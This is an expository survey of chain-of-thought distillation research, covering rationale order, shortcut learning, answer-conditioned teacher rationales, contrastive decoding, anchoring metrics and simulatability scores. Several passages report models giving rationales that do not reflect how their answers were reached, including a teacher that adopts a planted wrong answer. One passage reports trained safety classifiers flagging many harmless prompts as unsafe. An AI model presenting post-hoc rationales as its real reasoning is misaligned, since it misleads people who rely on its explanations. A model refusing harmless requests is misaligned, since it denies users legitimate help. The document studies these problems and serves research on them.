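One reason to train a student on rationales and answers as separate tasks is accuracy. Hsieh and colleagues trained T5 students of 220 million parameters on rationales from Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion. On ANLI, an inference dataset designed to be hard for language models, the student scored 43.6 per cent when trained on answers alone, 43.5 when trained to write the rationale and then the answer, and 49.6 when trained on the two as separate tasks. This multi-task student also beat the rationale-first student by 0.6 to 2.5 points on e-SNLI, CommonsenseQA and the arithmetic problems of SVAMP. A larger multi-task student, with 770 million parameters, outperformed PaLM on ANLI using 80 per cent of the training data.

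A newer variant, *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), gives the student a separate classification component for the answer and uses written reasoning only during training.

Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, made the most direct comparison of training with rationales before and after the answer. The teacher, Mistral-7B-Instruct, was given each question with its correct answer and wrote a rationale. Three students, GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B, were then trained on the same rationales, placed either before or after the answer. On all three datasets, every student did better with the rationale after the answer, by 0.6 to 9 points (3.3 on average).

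They also damaged the rationales to see what the students were learning from. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged here over the three students:

| Training text | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 66.5 | 58.4 | 69.8 |
| Rationale, then answer | 69.5 | 66.4 | 73.7 |
| Answer, then rationale | 72.0 | 70.6 | 76.9 |
| Rationale with its words shuffled, then answer | 26.6 | 38.5 | 32.9 |
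| Answer, then rationale with its words shuffled | 71.0 | 69.0 | 76.0 |
| Answer, then 15 key words from the rationale | 73.3 | 71.5 | 77.7 |
| Answer, then 15 words similar to the answer | 67.0 | 58.4 | 69.2 |

Rationales placed after the answer helped nearly as much when Wadhwa and colleagues shuffled their words into nonsense. Fifteen key words did slightly better than the full rationale, which averaged 36 tokens. Wadhwa and colleagues chose these words by estimating how much each word of a rationale contributed to the answer of a student that wrote its rationale first. Words that merely resembled the answer did not help, so the useful ones must have connected the answer to the question.

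These students answered before they wrote anything else, so they cannot have gained from reasoning in writing. They also did not need to see a coherent argument during training. One example in the paper is a question about whether a nerd or a bodybuilder can throw a baseball faster. The key words from its rationale include "bodybuilders", "strength", "throw" and "faster". A student trained on such a list may be learning something true about strength and throwing, or it may be learning word associations. Either could explain higher accuracy on similar questions.

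The collapse after shuffling in the rationale-first order is harder to interpret. It shows that text before the answer can affect the answer. But QuaRel questions have two options, so random guessing would score 50 per cent, and these students averaged 33. They must often have failed to give a usable answer. When Wadhwa and colleagues replaced many words with a mask symbol, the rationale-first students often wrote mask symbols until they reached the length limit. If a student fails to answer after learning to write incoherent rationales, that does not necessarily mean a student trained on coherent ones follows their reasoning.

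The experiment also has a flaw that affects the main comparison. In every worked example in the teacher's prompt, the rationale began by naming the answer, as in "The answer is B because", and the teacher's rationale for the baseball question did the same. If most of its other rationales did too, the rationale-first students also named the answer before giving any reason for it, then repeated it at the end. In that case Wadhwa and colleagues were comparing two kinds of post-rationalisation. Some of the margins are also small for the size of the tests. On 500 questions, roughly the size of the OpenBookQA and QuaRel test sets, a score of 70 per cent has a standard error of about 2 points. The result is persuasive because all nine comparisons agree.

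Putting the answer first does not always raise accuracy. When Wiegreffe and colleagues used human-written examples to train T5 to give a rationale after each label, accuracy fell from 69.2 to 64.8 per cent on three-option CoS-E and from 61.8 to 55.6 per cent on the five-option version, though it barely changed on e-SNLI. The five-option rationales are known to be noisy, but that noise does not explain the drop on the three-option version.

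Two experiments from 2026 found gains from label-first training in newer students. *Efficient Reasoning Distillation* (2026) fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter video-language model on 900 questions about film clips. The student improved strongly when the rationale came after the answer, but when it came before, performance got worse and the student developed a bias towards the last option in the list. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained a 400-million-parameter model to judge whether a user's prompt was safe. When they trained only a small set of added parameters, including a one-sentence reason after the verdict raised accuracy by 4.0 points, while a sentence of the same length with no content did not help. Wadhwa and colleagues also found that the words matter and extra length alone does not. Alderete and colleagues did not test putting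 the reason first.

A cleaner comparison would give both orders a rationale that does not reveal the answer. *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions* (2026) partly achieves this by training one model on both orders of exactly the same text, so only the order differs. But its rationales, like those of Wadhwa and colleagues, are written to fit the correct answer.

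Gains measured on older students may also not carry over to current ones, which already reason fairly well before distillation. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) compared distilled students with the same models before distillation. They used Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and five mathematics benchmarks. In most cases, training on a teacher's reasoning made the student worse. Distillation usually helped on 15 other reasoning tasks, which they chose because the teachers scored more than 30 points higher than the students. All of these students learned to write the rationale first, so the results do not show whether writing the answer first would have avoided the losses.

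The other reason to put the answer first is to save computation. A student that stops after its answer writes a few tokens, while one that reasons first would write about 40 on the data that Wadhwa and colleagues used, and far more on long problems. A mistake in the rationale also cannot affect an answer already given. Post-rationalisation is a sensible choice for a developer who needs only labels, for example to filter millions of messages, and nobody has to see the rationale. It becomes a problem when someone presents the rationale as the reason for the label.

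The case for answering first is weaker when the task needs several steps. Most of the datasets in these comparisons are multiple-choice questions that ask for one piece of common sense or science, so they need little written reasoning. On a multi-step task, an answer-first student has to do every step internally before its first token. The models of Pengmei and colleagues failed to do this when they had to chain facts.

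### Does learning to explain weaken a shortcut?

Even if a student's rationale has no effect on its answer, training on rationales might still teach it to rely on better features. Camburu and colleagues found a reason to hope so when they trained two networks on the hypothesis alone, one to predict the label and the other to write the explanation. Out of 100 test pairs, the first got 66 labels right, but the second got only about 7 explanations right. Artifacts in the hypothesis are enough to predict most of the labels but to write very few of the explanations, so a student that has to write correct explanations must learn something else, though it does not have to use what it learned when it chooses the label.

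Ross and colleagues tested this on six versions of BART, T5 and GPT-2, with 140 to 774 million parameters. They trained over 700 models on between 1,000 and 100,000 examples, either with human rationales after the label or without rationales. To measure reliance on correlations, they looked for words that appeared with particular labels more often than expected by chance. They found 3,496 such words in SNLI's training set and 43 in CommonsenseQA's, including "fountain", which tended to appear in correct answers. They then selected "hard" test questions, on which these correlations favor a wrong answer. For natural language inference, they added outside test sets, including HANS, which detects models that judge by the word overlap between two sentences.

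Learning to explain made the BART and GPT-2 models more robust on natural language inference when there was little training data. With more data, it made every model except the larger BART worse on the hard questions. It made both T5 models worse on HANS with any amount of data. On CommonsenseQA the results varied with the model, and most of the improvements on hard questions were within measurement uncertainty. The larger model in each family usually gained more or lost less. Ross and colleagues did not find out why more data turned a benefit into a harm. They did find that changes in ordinary test accuracy did not reliably predict changes in robustness, so a developer who checks only test accuracy could miss a loss of robustness.

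The content of the rationales affected accuracy. Ross and colleagues trained the larger BART on 1,000 SNLI examples, and its accuracy on the hard questions rose by 2.0 points with the real rationales but fell by 2.5 when each example had another example's rationale. This is consistent with the shuffling result from Wadhwa and colleagues, who kept each rationale with its own question and scrambled only its words. On CommonsenseQA, explanations of why the correct option was right improved accuracy on hard questions by 2.2 points, while explanations of why the other options were wrong reduced it by 3.7. Overall accuracy still fell when the explanations of the wrong options were cut to the same maximum length as those of the correct option. Ross and colleagues suggest one possible reason, which is that text about the wrong options has less to do with the correct answer. That would fit the finding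 that students benefit from words connecting the question to the answer.

In *Explanation-based Finetuning Makes Models More Robust to Spurious Cues*, Ludan, Meng and colleagues (2023) planted correlations in the training data and trained GPT-3 to explain before answering. In one training set of social media posts, every offensive post mentioned a username and no harmless post did. GPT-3 trained on the labels alone then labelled a user's excited post about a new *Planet of the Apes* film as offensive, apparently because it mentioned a username. GPT-3 trained to explain before answering classified the post correctly.

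For the main experiments, Ludan and colleagues chose 1,000 training examples per dataset so that a cue, such as text length or the tense of the first verb, matched the label perfectly. The test sets lacked this pattern. The table shows results for the largest GPT-3 model, averaged over four cues. The correlation is 1 if the model's predictions always follow the cue and 0 if they are unrelated to it.

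| Dataset | Accuracy, labels only | Accuracy, explanation first | Correlation with cue, labels only | Correlation with cue, explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE (which sentence makes sense) | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CREAK (is a claim true) | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| e-SNLI (does one sentence entail another) | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| SBIC (is a post offensive) | 67.9 | 70.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

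Explaining first helped most where the model had relied heavily on the cue. Without a planted cue, explaining first lowered accuracy by 1 to 4 points on three of the datasets and raised it by 0.8 on CREAK. When Ludan and colleagues varied the strength of one cue on e-SNLI, explaining first was better only once the correlation between cue and label exceeded about 0.8, which few natural correlations do.

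The results for smaller models matter more for distillation, and they are less encouraging. For the smallest GPT-3 model, which Ludan and colleagues put at 2.7 billion parameters, explaining first reduced the correlation between predictions and the cue only from 0.73 to 0.61. If both are evenly split, the predictions matched the cue about 80 per cent of the time instead of 86. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points when the training data contained a cue but fell by 13.2 points when it did not. For the base versions of T5 and BART, which are smaller still, the correlation fell but accuracy did not improve. These models still followed the cue much of the time, even with their own explanation available as context for the answer.

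Even the largest model's improvement does not show that its answers came from its explanations. Swapping explanations between training examples with the same label, which made them unrelated to the input, still gave about a quarter of the accuracy gain. Ludan and colleagues suspect that having to write anything distracts the model from the cue. They also tried explanations that GPT-3 had written after seeing the correct label, which is closer to distillation. These gave most of the benefit of human explanations, with gains of 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on e-SNLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for the human ones.

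Explaining before the answer reduced reliance on correlations and explaining afterwards often increased it, but these two studies don't establish that order caused the difference. Neither trained the same model in both orders, and they differ in too many other ways. Ross and colleagues used small models, natural correlations and up to 100,000 examples, while Ludan and colleagues used models of up to 175 billion parameters, planted cues and 1,000 examples. Where their conditions were most similar, with little data and a larger model within its family, both found some benefit from explanations.

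Models trained to give a reason after the label may still rely on shortcuts, as recent work on safety classifiers by Alderete and colleagues suggests. All their trained models, including those that learned to give a reason, beat a larger, untrained model of eight billion parameters on prompts like those in the training data. On harmless prompts that look harmful, however, the trained models wrongly flagged 27 to 66 per cent as unsafe, compared with 2 to 3 per cent for the untrained model. Models that react to alarming words would be expected to make such errors, but Alderete and colleagues did not isolate that cue. They note that the large share of unsafe prompts in the training data may have contributed.

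## Teacher explanations written with the answer known

A student learns to write explanations from its teacher's rationales, many of which are poor. Wang and colleagues examined 100 rationales that GPT-3 had written for StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that leave the necessary reasoning steps unstated. Of these, 42 per cent added no information to the question, and 37 per cent did not justify the answer. When a rationale has no bearing on the answer, the student can reduce its loss on the answer only by using the question.

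One remedy is to show the teacher the correct answer before it writes. This makes it easier for the teacher to write a relevant rationale, but the student will later have to write its own without knowing the answer.

### Free reasoning and rationalisation

Developers collect training rationales in two main ways. In the first, the teacher reasons freely and they keep only the rationales that end in the correct answer, as Li and colleagues did with GPT-3. This method produces no rationales for questions the teacher gets wrong, which are often the hardest. In the second, developers give the teacher the question and the answer and ask for the reasoning that connects them.

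*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) was an early method that combined the two. It used GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, as its own teacher. The model first tried every training question, and the researchers kept the rationales that led to correct answers. For each question it had failed, they marked the correct option in the prompt and asked again, a step they called rationalisation. They then deleted the mark and trained the model on the resulting rationales as if it had reasoned without help. The improved model wrote the next round of rationales.

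Rationalisation raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 68.8 to 72.5 per cent. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it raised accuracy only from 10.1 to 10.7 per cent, and the run with rationalisation also had ten more rounds of training. Rationalisation had added solutions that reached the right answer for only about 0.5 per cent of the GSM8K training problems.

Both methods check only the final answer, and Zelikman and colleagues list bad rationales that ended in correct answers. One question was what someone might get from learning about science. The model wrote that the answer must be something one gets from learning about science, that learning about science would increase knowledge, and that the answer was therefore "increased knowledge". Another question involved a man waiting for his wife to arrive from France. The model wrote that people wait for flights at airports, but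 chose the train station, which was the dataset's answer. This mismatch occurred in experiments where the training text included some hints, and the model had apparently learned to copy the hinted option regardless of its rationale.

The check is especially weak on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a teacher reasons soundly in 10 of 100 attempts and gets 9 of those right. In the other 90, it writes nonsense and picks one of five options at random, so it guesses correctly 18 times. Only a third of the rationales that pass the check are then sound. If the question has no options and a lucky guess succeeds once in 100 attempts, about nine in ten of the rationales that pass are sound.

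### What changes when the teacher sees the answer

The student must learn to write a rationale $r$ from the question $q$ alone, which means sampling from $P(r \mid q)$. A teacher that sees the answer $a$ samples from $P(r \mid q, a)$ instead. Filtering free attempts also favours some rationales over others. By Bayes' rule, those that pass the check follow the distribution

$$P(r \mid q)\,\frac{P(a \mid q, r)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

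which gives more weight to rationales that tend to lead to the right answer. But the teacher wrote every one of them without knowing the answer. Under rationalisation, it can write text that it would almost never have produced from the question alone.

This matters most when the teacher states the answer early. If the teacher begins a rationale for a mathematics problem by saying that the result should be 42, the student has to predict "42" before it has worked through any of the problem. It can reduce its loss on that word only by guessing the answer from the question, so training on the rationale teaches it a shortcut. The rest of the rationale then explains an answer already given.

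To measure the cost, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, had Qwen3-8B write two rationales for each of 935 mathematics problems. For one it saw only the problem. For the other it also saw the answer and had to produce reasoning that arrived there. They kept only rationales with correct final answers and trained two copies of the model in the same way. The table gives their accuracy in per cent:

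| Test | Trained on free reasoning | Trained on reasoning towards a known answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 95.4 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500, competition problems | 95.1 | 78.9 |
| AIME 2024 and 2025, harder competition problems | 71.7 | 44.4 |

The untrained model scored 95.2 per cent on MATH-500, so training on the free rationales did no harm there, but training on the answer-shown rationales lowered the score a great deal. Length does not explain the loss. The answer-shown rationales were usually shorter, but when Lee and colleagues cut the free rationales to the same length, a student trained on them still scored 95.0 per cent.

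Rationales written with the answer shown stated the final answer within their first fifth 47 per cent of the time, compared with 27 per cent for those written without it. The students learned the same pattern. On test problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the student trained on answer-shown rationales stated its answer early 45 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for the other student. An early answer can be a guess that the model goes on to check, so this alone does not prove that the later reasoning had no effect on the answer.

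Lee and colleagues also linked the early answers to the loss of accuracy. They trained a student only on the 438 answer-shown rationales in which the answer appeared early, and it scored 64.2 per cent on MATH-500. They then deleted the line that first stated the answer in each rationale, about 1.4 per cent of the text, and trained again. The score rose to 88.8 per cent, compared with 94.0 per cent when they trained on free rationales for the same problems.

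How the teacher is told to use the answer matters more than whether it is given the answer. Telling the teacher to work from scratch and give the answer only at the end reduced the loss on MATH-500 from 16.2 points to 4.3. Two more neutral instructions reduced it to 1.3 and 0.7 points.

Rationalising only the failed problems, as in *STaR*, still lowered Qwen3-8B's MATH-500 score by 4.0 points, whereas it had helped GPT-J on CommonsenseQA. GPT-J started from a much lower score and had more to gain from extra examples. The tasks also differ, since commonsense questions need little derivation. Lee and colleagues found no loss on two multiple-choice benchmarks, but the students they tested had been trained on mathematics. This result does not show that rationales written with the answer shown are harmless for training on commonsense questions.

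*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tests the teacher more directly, by replacing the correct answer it is given with a wrong one. The teacher reproduced the wrong answer 59.1 per cent of the time, about 46 points above the chance rate, whereas a teacher that derives its answer should mostly ignore the swap. In one trace it declared the planted option correct and used that to rule out the others. Its students, which learned from its word-by-word probabilities, gained 2.0 points in science and 0.3 in mathematics. Students of a teacher with a specially trained prompt and no access to the answer gained 9.9 and 8.1 points.

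### Contrastive decoding

Wang and colleagues worried about the opposite problem. Their teacher, the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, often wrote irrelevant explanations even when given the correct answer. To address this, they used contrastive decoding, which favors words that the answer makes more likely.

Under ordinary greedy decoding, the teacher picks the most probable next token at each step, given its worked examples $p$, the question, the correct answer $a^*$ and the text so far:

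$$t_i = \arg\max_t \; \log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})$$

Many such tokens would be probable whatever the answer was. To find the ones that depend on it, Wang and colleagues run the same model again with an altered answer $a'$ and compute how much the correct answer raises each token's probability:

$$G(t) = \log \frac{P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i})}{P(t \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})}$$

They add this to the original score, so the teacher picks the token with the highest value of

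$$\log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) + G(t) = 2\log P(t \mid p, q, a^*, t_{<i}) - \log P(t \mid p, q, a', t_{<i})$$

This is the same as ranking tokens by the square of the first probability divided by the second. Suppose that "body" has a probability of 0.5 with either answer, while "bending" has 0.3 with the correct answer and 0.1 with the altered one. Greedy decoding picks "body". Contrastive decoding gives "body" a score of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and "bending" a score of 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, so it picks "bending". The formula can also give a high score to a very unlikely token. A token with a probability of 0.001 with the correct answer and 0.000001 with the altered one scores 1.0, higher than either word.

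The altered answer can be an empty string or a wrong answer. An empty string penalises words that are likely even without an answer, and a wrong answer also penalises words that would support the other side. On the strawberry question, where the correct answer is "no", the teacher wrote three rationales, each followed by the same conclusion in slightly different words:

- With greedy decoding, it wrote that the back is part of the body and is not a fruit.
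- With an empty string as the contrast, it wrote that manual labour can cause back pain.
- With "yes" as the contrast, it wrote that the spine is needed to support the body.

The second and third are at least about backs and work, though neither mentions bending. Another question was whether the writer Sam Harris worships the Hindu god Shiva. With greedy decoding, the teacher wrote that Harris is a Hindu and therefore does not worship Shiva. With either contrast, it wrote that he is an atheist.

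Three people judged 100 rationales for StrategyQA. The table gives the share that passed each test:

| Decoding | Grammatical | Adds new information | Supports the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| Contrast with an empty string | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Contrast with a wrong answer | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

The improvement over greedy decoding is substantial, but the sample is too small to say much about the gap between 0.58 and 0.63. The judges also agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Even with the best method, more than a third of the rationales did not support the answer. One rationale that the judges rated above its greedy counterpart was that a dozen pickles are bad for high blood pressure because they contain 0.5 grams of sodium, when the recommended daily intake is 2,400 milligrams. By those figures,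 the pickles supply about a fifth of the daily amount.

The results of an automatic test matched the judges' ratings. Wang and colleagues trained a separate model, called a simulator, to predict the answer, and measured how much the rationales improved its accuracy. On all four of their datasets, contrastive rationales improved accuracy more than greedy or human-written ones, and contrasting with a wrong answer worked best. But all the strawberry rationales above end by stating the answer, and a simulator can copy a stated answer without using the reasoning before it.

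### Measuring dependence on the answer

In *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the answer's influence on the rationale, which Wang and colleagues tried to increase. They worked with requests that people had typed to chatbots, so the "answer" was a whole reply. They gave a model the request and a finished reply, and it wrote the reasoning that might have led to that reply. They measured in three ways how much the reasoning depended on the reply.

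Lexical anchoring is the share of the reply's distinctive words that also appear in the reasoning:

$$A_{\text{lex}} = \frac{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,\min(n_r(w), n_a(w))}{\sum_w \mathrm{idf}(w)\,n_a(w)}$$

Here $n_r(w)$ and $n_a(w)$ count how often a word $w$ occurs in the reasoning and the reply, and $\mathrm{idf}(w)$ gives rare words more weight. The sums leave out very common words and words already in the request.

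Trajectory anchoring measures how much easier the next token becomes to predict when the model can see the reply. It is the average fall in entropy, the uncertainty about the next token:

$$A_{\text{traj}} = \frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{t} \Big[ H(\cdot \mid q, r_{<t}) - H(\cdot \mid q, a, r_{<t}) \Big]$$

If four next words are equally likely without the reply and only two are with it, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and that position contributes 1 bit. Peng and colleagues measured this drop at five points in each text to save computation.

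Probabilistic anchoring works in the other direction and measures how much easier the reply becomes to predict after reading the reasoning. If $\ell(a \mid c)$ is the average log-probability per token of the reply in a context $c$, then

$$A_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(a \mid q, r) - \ell(a \mid q)}{-\ell(a \mid q)}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. If the average is −2 without the reasoning and −1.5 with it, the score is 0.25.

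An obvious way to reduce the dependence is to forbid the teacher to reveal the reply. Peng and colleagues tried two such prompts. The stronger one added that any leak would bring severe punishment "by the Almighty Ruler". The table shows their results for Qwen3-4B, on a scale where 0 is the average for reasoning written without the reply and 50 is the median of the four methods:

| Instruction to the teacher | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic |
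|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 |
| Do not reveal the reply | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 |
| The same, with a threat | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

The prohibitions slightly reduced the overlap in words but made each step more dependent on the reply. Peng and colleagues compare this with ironic process theory in psychology, which holds that people who try not to think of a white bear think of it more. On their account, the model has to keep track of the reply in order to avoid revealing it. They suggest looking for this in the model's attention and internal activity but have not done so.

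A simpler explanation may be that text written to avoid certain words still depends on which words they are. If the teacher is not allowed to write "bending", a reader who knows this can rule that word out and predict the next word more easily.

The effect is also fragile. On Qwen3-8B, trajectory anchoring rose only from 49.6 to 50.8 with the plain prohibition and to 50.4 with the threat. An earlier version of the work used a measure based on how entropy varies within a text. The same pattern appeared at first but largely disappeared when Peng and colleagues calibrated that measure against reasoning written without the reply. They later replaced the measure.

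These results are consistent with the finding by Lee and colleagues that a better instruction removes most of the harm. Lee and colleagues told the teacher to derive the answer from scratch, whereas the prompts behind these results told it what to hide. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) does both. Its prompt gives the teacher a student's failed draft, the relevant documents and the correct answer, which is labelled "a checking hint, not evidence". The teacher must derive the answer from the documents and may not mention that it was given the answer.

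### A skeleton before the reasoning

The last row of the table shows the method Peng and colleagues propose. The teacher first writes a skeleton, usually of 6 to 12 steps. Each step has one of eight tags, such as planning, inference or evaluation, and a short description of what to do that leaves out the result. For example, the description may be "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The teacher then writes the full reasoning, using the skeleton as a guide.

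This is meant to limit how much information about the reply can pass through the plan. For a given request, the reasoning can contain at most the information about the reply that is in the skeleton, plus whatever the reasoning adds once the skeleton is known. A choice among eight tags carries at most 3 bits, so ten tags carry at most 30, and the descriptions should add little if they stay abstract. But the teacher sees the reply in both stages, so nothing limits what the reasoning adds beyond the skeleton. The reduction in the table is an experimental result and does not follow from the bound.

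Peng and colleagues then trained students on 100,000 examples of each kind. In a further variant, they first fine-tuned the teacher to write in the skeleton format. These are the scores for a Qwen3-8B student:

| Teacher's method | ArenaHard (chat) | MultiChallenge (long conversations) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | AIME 2025 (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
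| Neutral | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Do not reveal the reply | 51.5 | 35.5 | 51.0 | 35.0 |
| The same, with a threat | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, fine-tuned teacher | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

The skeleton method is the best of the trained options, but on science and mathematics this student would have done better without further training. Peng and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contain little competition mathematics. The prohibitions hurt performance in long conversations but helped slightly on ordinary chat, so the higher trajectory anchoring did not make the students worse on every task.

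Peng and colleagues also compared these methods with free reasoning, which is written without the reply, on a smaller set of 16,000 examples. On ArenaHard, free reasoning scored 45.2, the neutral answer-shown method 44.0, the skeleton 48.2 and the skeleton with a fine-tuned teacher 55.1. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from weaker dependence on the reply, because planning before writing could help on its own. They did not have the teacher write the reasoning from the skeleton without seeing the reply, which would separate the two effects. The printed loss for the students of the fine-tuned teacher also includes the reply as an input, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of preparing them to work without it.

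### Learning from expert solutions

Even the teacher may be unable to solve very hard problems, but a human expert may have written a solution. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, distinguish two kinds of shortcut in such material. The first is that experts skip steps their readers can fill in. A model can restore those steps by rewriting the solution in more detail, but because it knows the result, it may take the second kind of shortcut and force a calculation to reach it.

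In their method, the student's own starting model does the rewriting and is given the expert solution. For models that already reason at length, the student proposes each token without access to the solution. A copy with access accepts the token if it assigns it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise replaces it with one of its own. This keeps the text close to what the student would write on its own.

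To discourage forced steps, Mendes and colleagues use a third copy that sees only a list of the solution's intermediate results and, where there is one, the final answer. This copy is likely to jump from one result to the next without justification. At each position in the text, the loss is

$$D(M \,\|\, M_{\text{full}}) - \gamma\, D(M \,\|\, M_{\text{results}})$$

where $M$ is the student's distribution over the next token and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are equal and grows as they differ. The student moves towards the copy with the full solution and away from the copy with only the results. For $\gamma$ below 1, the distribution that minimises this loss is proportional to

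$$\left(\frac{M_{\text{full}}}{M_{\text{results}}^{\,\gamma}}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0.5$ this is $M_{\text{full}}^2 / M_{\text{results}}$, the same form as the contrastive decoding score. Mendes and colleagues chose $\gamma = 0.1$, a much weaker correction. Wang and colleagues use the contrast to favour words that the answer makes likely, while this method uses it to penalise words that can be produced from the results alone.

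They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 417 competition problems that it had failed in all 32 attempts. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the chance that at least one of 128 attempts was right rose from 51.7 to 63.3 per cent, but the accuracy of a single attempt fell from 9.8 to 8.8 per cent. On two harder benchmarks, the model also improved over many attempts, but its single-attempt accuracy barely changed. The method therefore seems to have broadened the range of solutions the model could find.

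Training directly on the expert solutions, or on *STaR*-style rationales, made the model worse. Models that imitated the expert solutions or the rewritten ones also did best on the training problems, as one would expect if they had learned steps that work only when the answer is known. But Mendes and colleagues measured only whether answers were right, and did not alter the reasoning to see whether the answers changed.

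### Should a rationale give the answer away?

Wang and colleagues want rationales tied more closely to the answer, and Peng and colleagues want them tied less closely. On paper they are measuring almost the same thing. Add up $G$ over a whole rationale, using the empty string as the contrast. If the model's probabilities are consistent with one another, the chain rule and Bayes' rule give

$$\sum_i \log \frac{P(r_i \mid q, a, r_{<i})}{P(r_i \mid q, r_{<i})} = \log \frac{P(r \mid q, a)}{P(r \mid q)} = \log \frac{P(a \mid q, r)}{P(a \mid q)}$$

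Contrastive decoding is meant to increase the left side. Peng and colleagues try to reduce probabilistic anchoring, whose numerator is the right side divided by the length of the answer. Trajectory anchoring is closely related, since averaging the left side over many examples gives the total fall in entropy. Real language models are not perfectly consistent, which is one reason a prohibition could raise one score and slightly lower another.

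The two groups apply this quantity to very different kinds of answers. For a yes/no question, a rationale can reveal at most about one bit if both answers were equally likely beforehand, and a rationale that reveals nothing is useless. A chatbot's reply can be hundreds of words long, and reasoning that makes its exact wording predictable probably contains text copied from it. But the neutral rationales that Peng and colleagues studied removed only 5.8 per cent of the uncertainty about the reply, and the skeleton ones 4.6 per cent. The scale from 0 to 100 makes this difference look larger.

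Neither score distinguishes a rationale that derives the answer from one that leaks it. For the sum of 36 and 59, adding the digits and carrying the one makes 95 almost certain, and so does a rationale that just says "it is 95". The two differ in when the answer becomes predictable, which happens as the work proceeds in a derivation but can happen in the first line of a leak. Peng and colleagues tracked this, and the result does not entirely favour their method. A quarter of the way through, the skeleton rationales had revealed more about the reply than the neutral ones had, and they revealed less only towards the end.

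The student must be able to write the rationale from the question, which is harder when the teacher relied on knowing the answer. It must also be able to get the answer from the rationale, which is impossible when the rationale is irrelevant. Each group worked on one of these abilities. Wang and colleagues found that their contrastive rationales generally made students' answers easier to predict from their explanations, while accuracy stayed about the same. Peng and colleagues found higher benchmark scores but did not test whether the students' answers depended on their reasoning. Sound reasoning that the teacher wrote without the answer supports both abilities, but developers can get it only for questions the teacher can solve.

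## Testing whether the answer depends on the explanation

Researchers have two ways to test whether a student's answer depends on its rationale. One is to give the rationale to a simulator and measure how much it improves the simulator's predictions of the student's answer. This is convenient, but it doesn't intervene on the student itself. The other is to change the student's rationale and check whether its answer changes.

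### Predicting the answer from the rationale

If an explanation reflects how a model behaves, reading it should help someone predict what the model will do. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) based a score on this idea in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They trained a small T5 model, the simulator, to predict the answers of the model under test. During training they sometimes hid the question and sometimes the explanation, so the simulator learned to predict from either one alone as well as from both.

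A simulator can succeed even if the explanation is useless. The question alone may be enough, so they subtract the simulator's accuracy without the rationale. The rationale may also simply state the answer, which they call leakage. They count a rationale as leaking if the simulator can predict the answer from it without seeing the question. They then calculate the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking rationales and average the two:

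$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{group } k}\big[s_i(q,r) - s_i(q)\big], \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1\right)$$

Here $s_i(q,r)$ is 1 if the simulator predicts the answer to item $i$ from the question and the rationale, and 0 if it does not, while $s_i(q)$ is the same for the question alone. Group 1 contains the $n_1$ items with leaking rationales and group 0 the $n_0$ others. Suppose that 80 of 100 rationales leak:

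| | Items | Right without the rationale | Right with it | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 50 | 78 | 0.35 |
| Not leaking | 20 | 10 | 8 | −0.10 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 86 | 0.26 |

All of the improvement came from rationales that give the answer away, which raised the simulator's accuracy by 0.35, while the others lowered it by 0.10. The raw gain is 0.26, but LAS is the average of the two groups' effects, which is 0.125.

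The equal weighting makes the score noisy when one group is small. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak about 85 per cent of the time on CommonsenseQA and 97 per cent on SNLI. At 97 per cent, each non-leaking explanation has as much weight as 32 leaking ones. The test for leakage is also crude, because on a yes/no question a simulator that gets no information from a rationale still predicts the answer by chance about half the time, and the rationale then counts as leaking.

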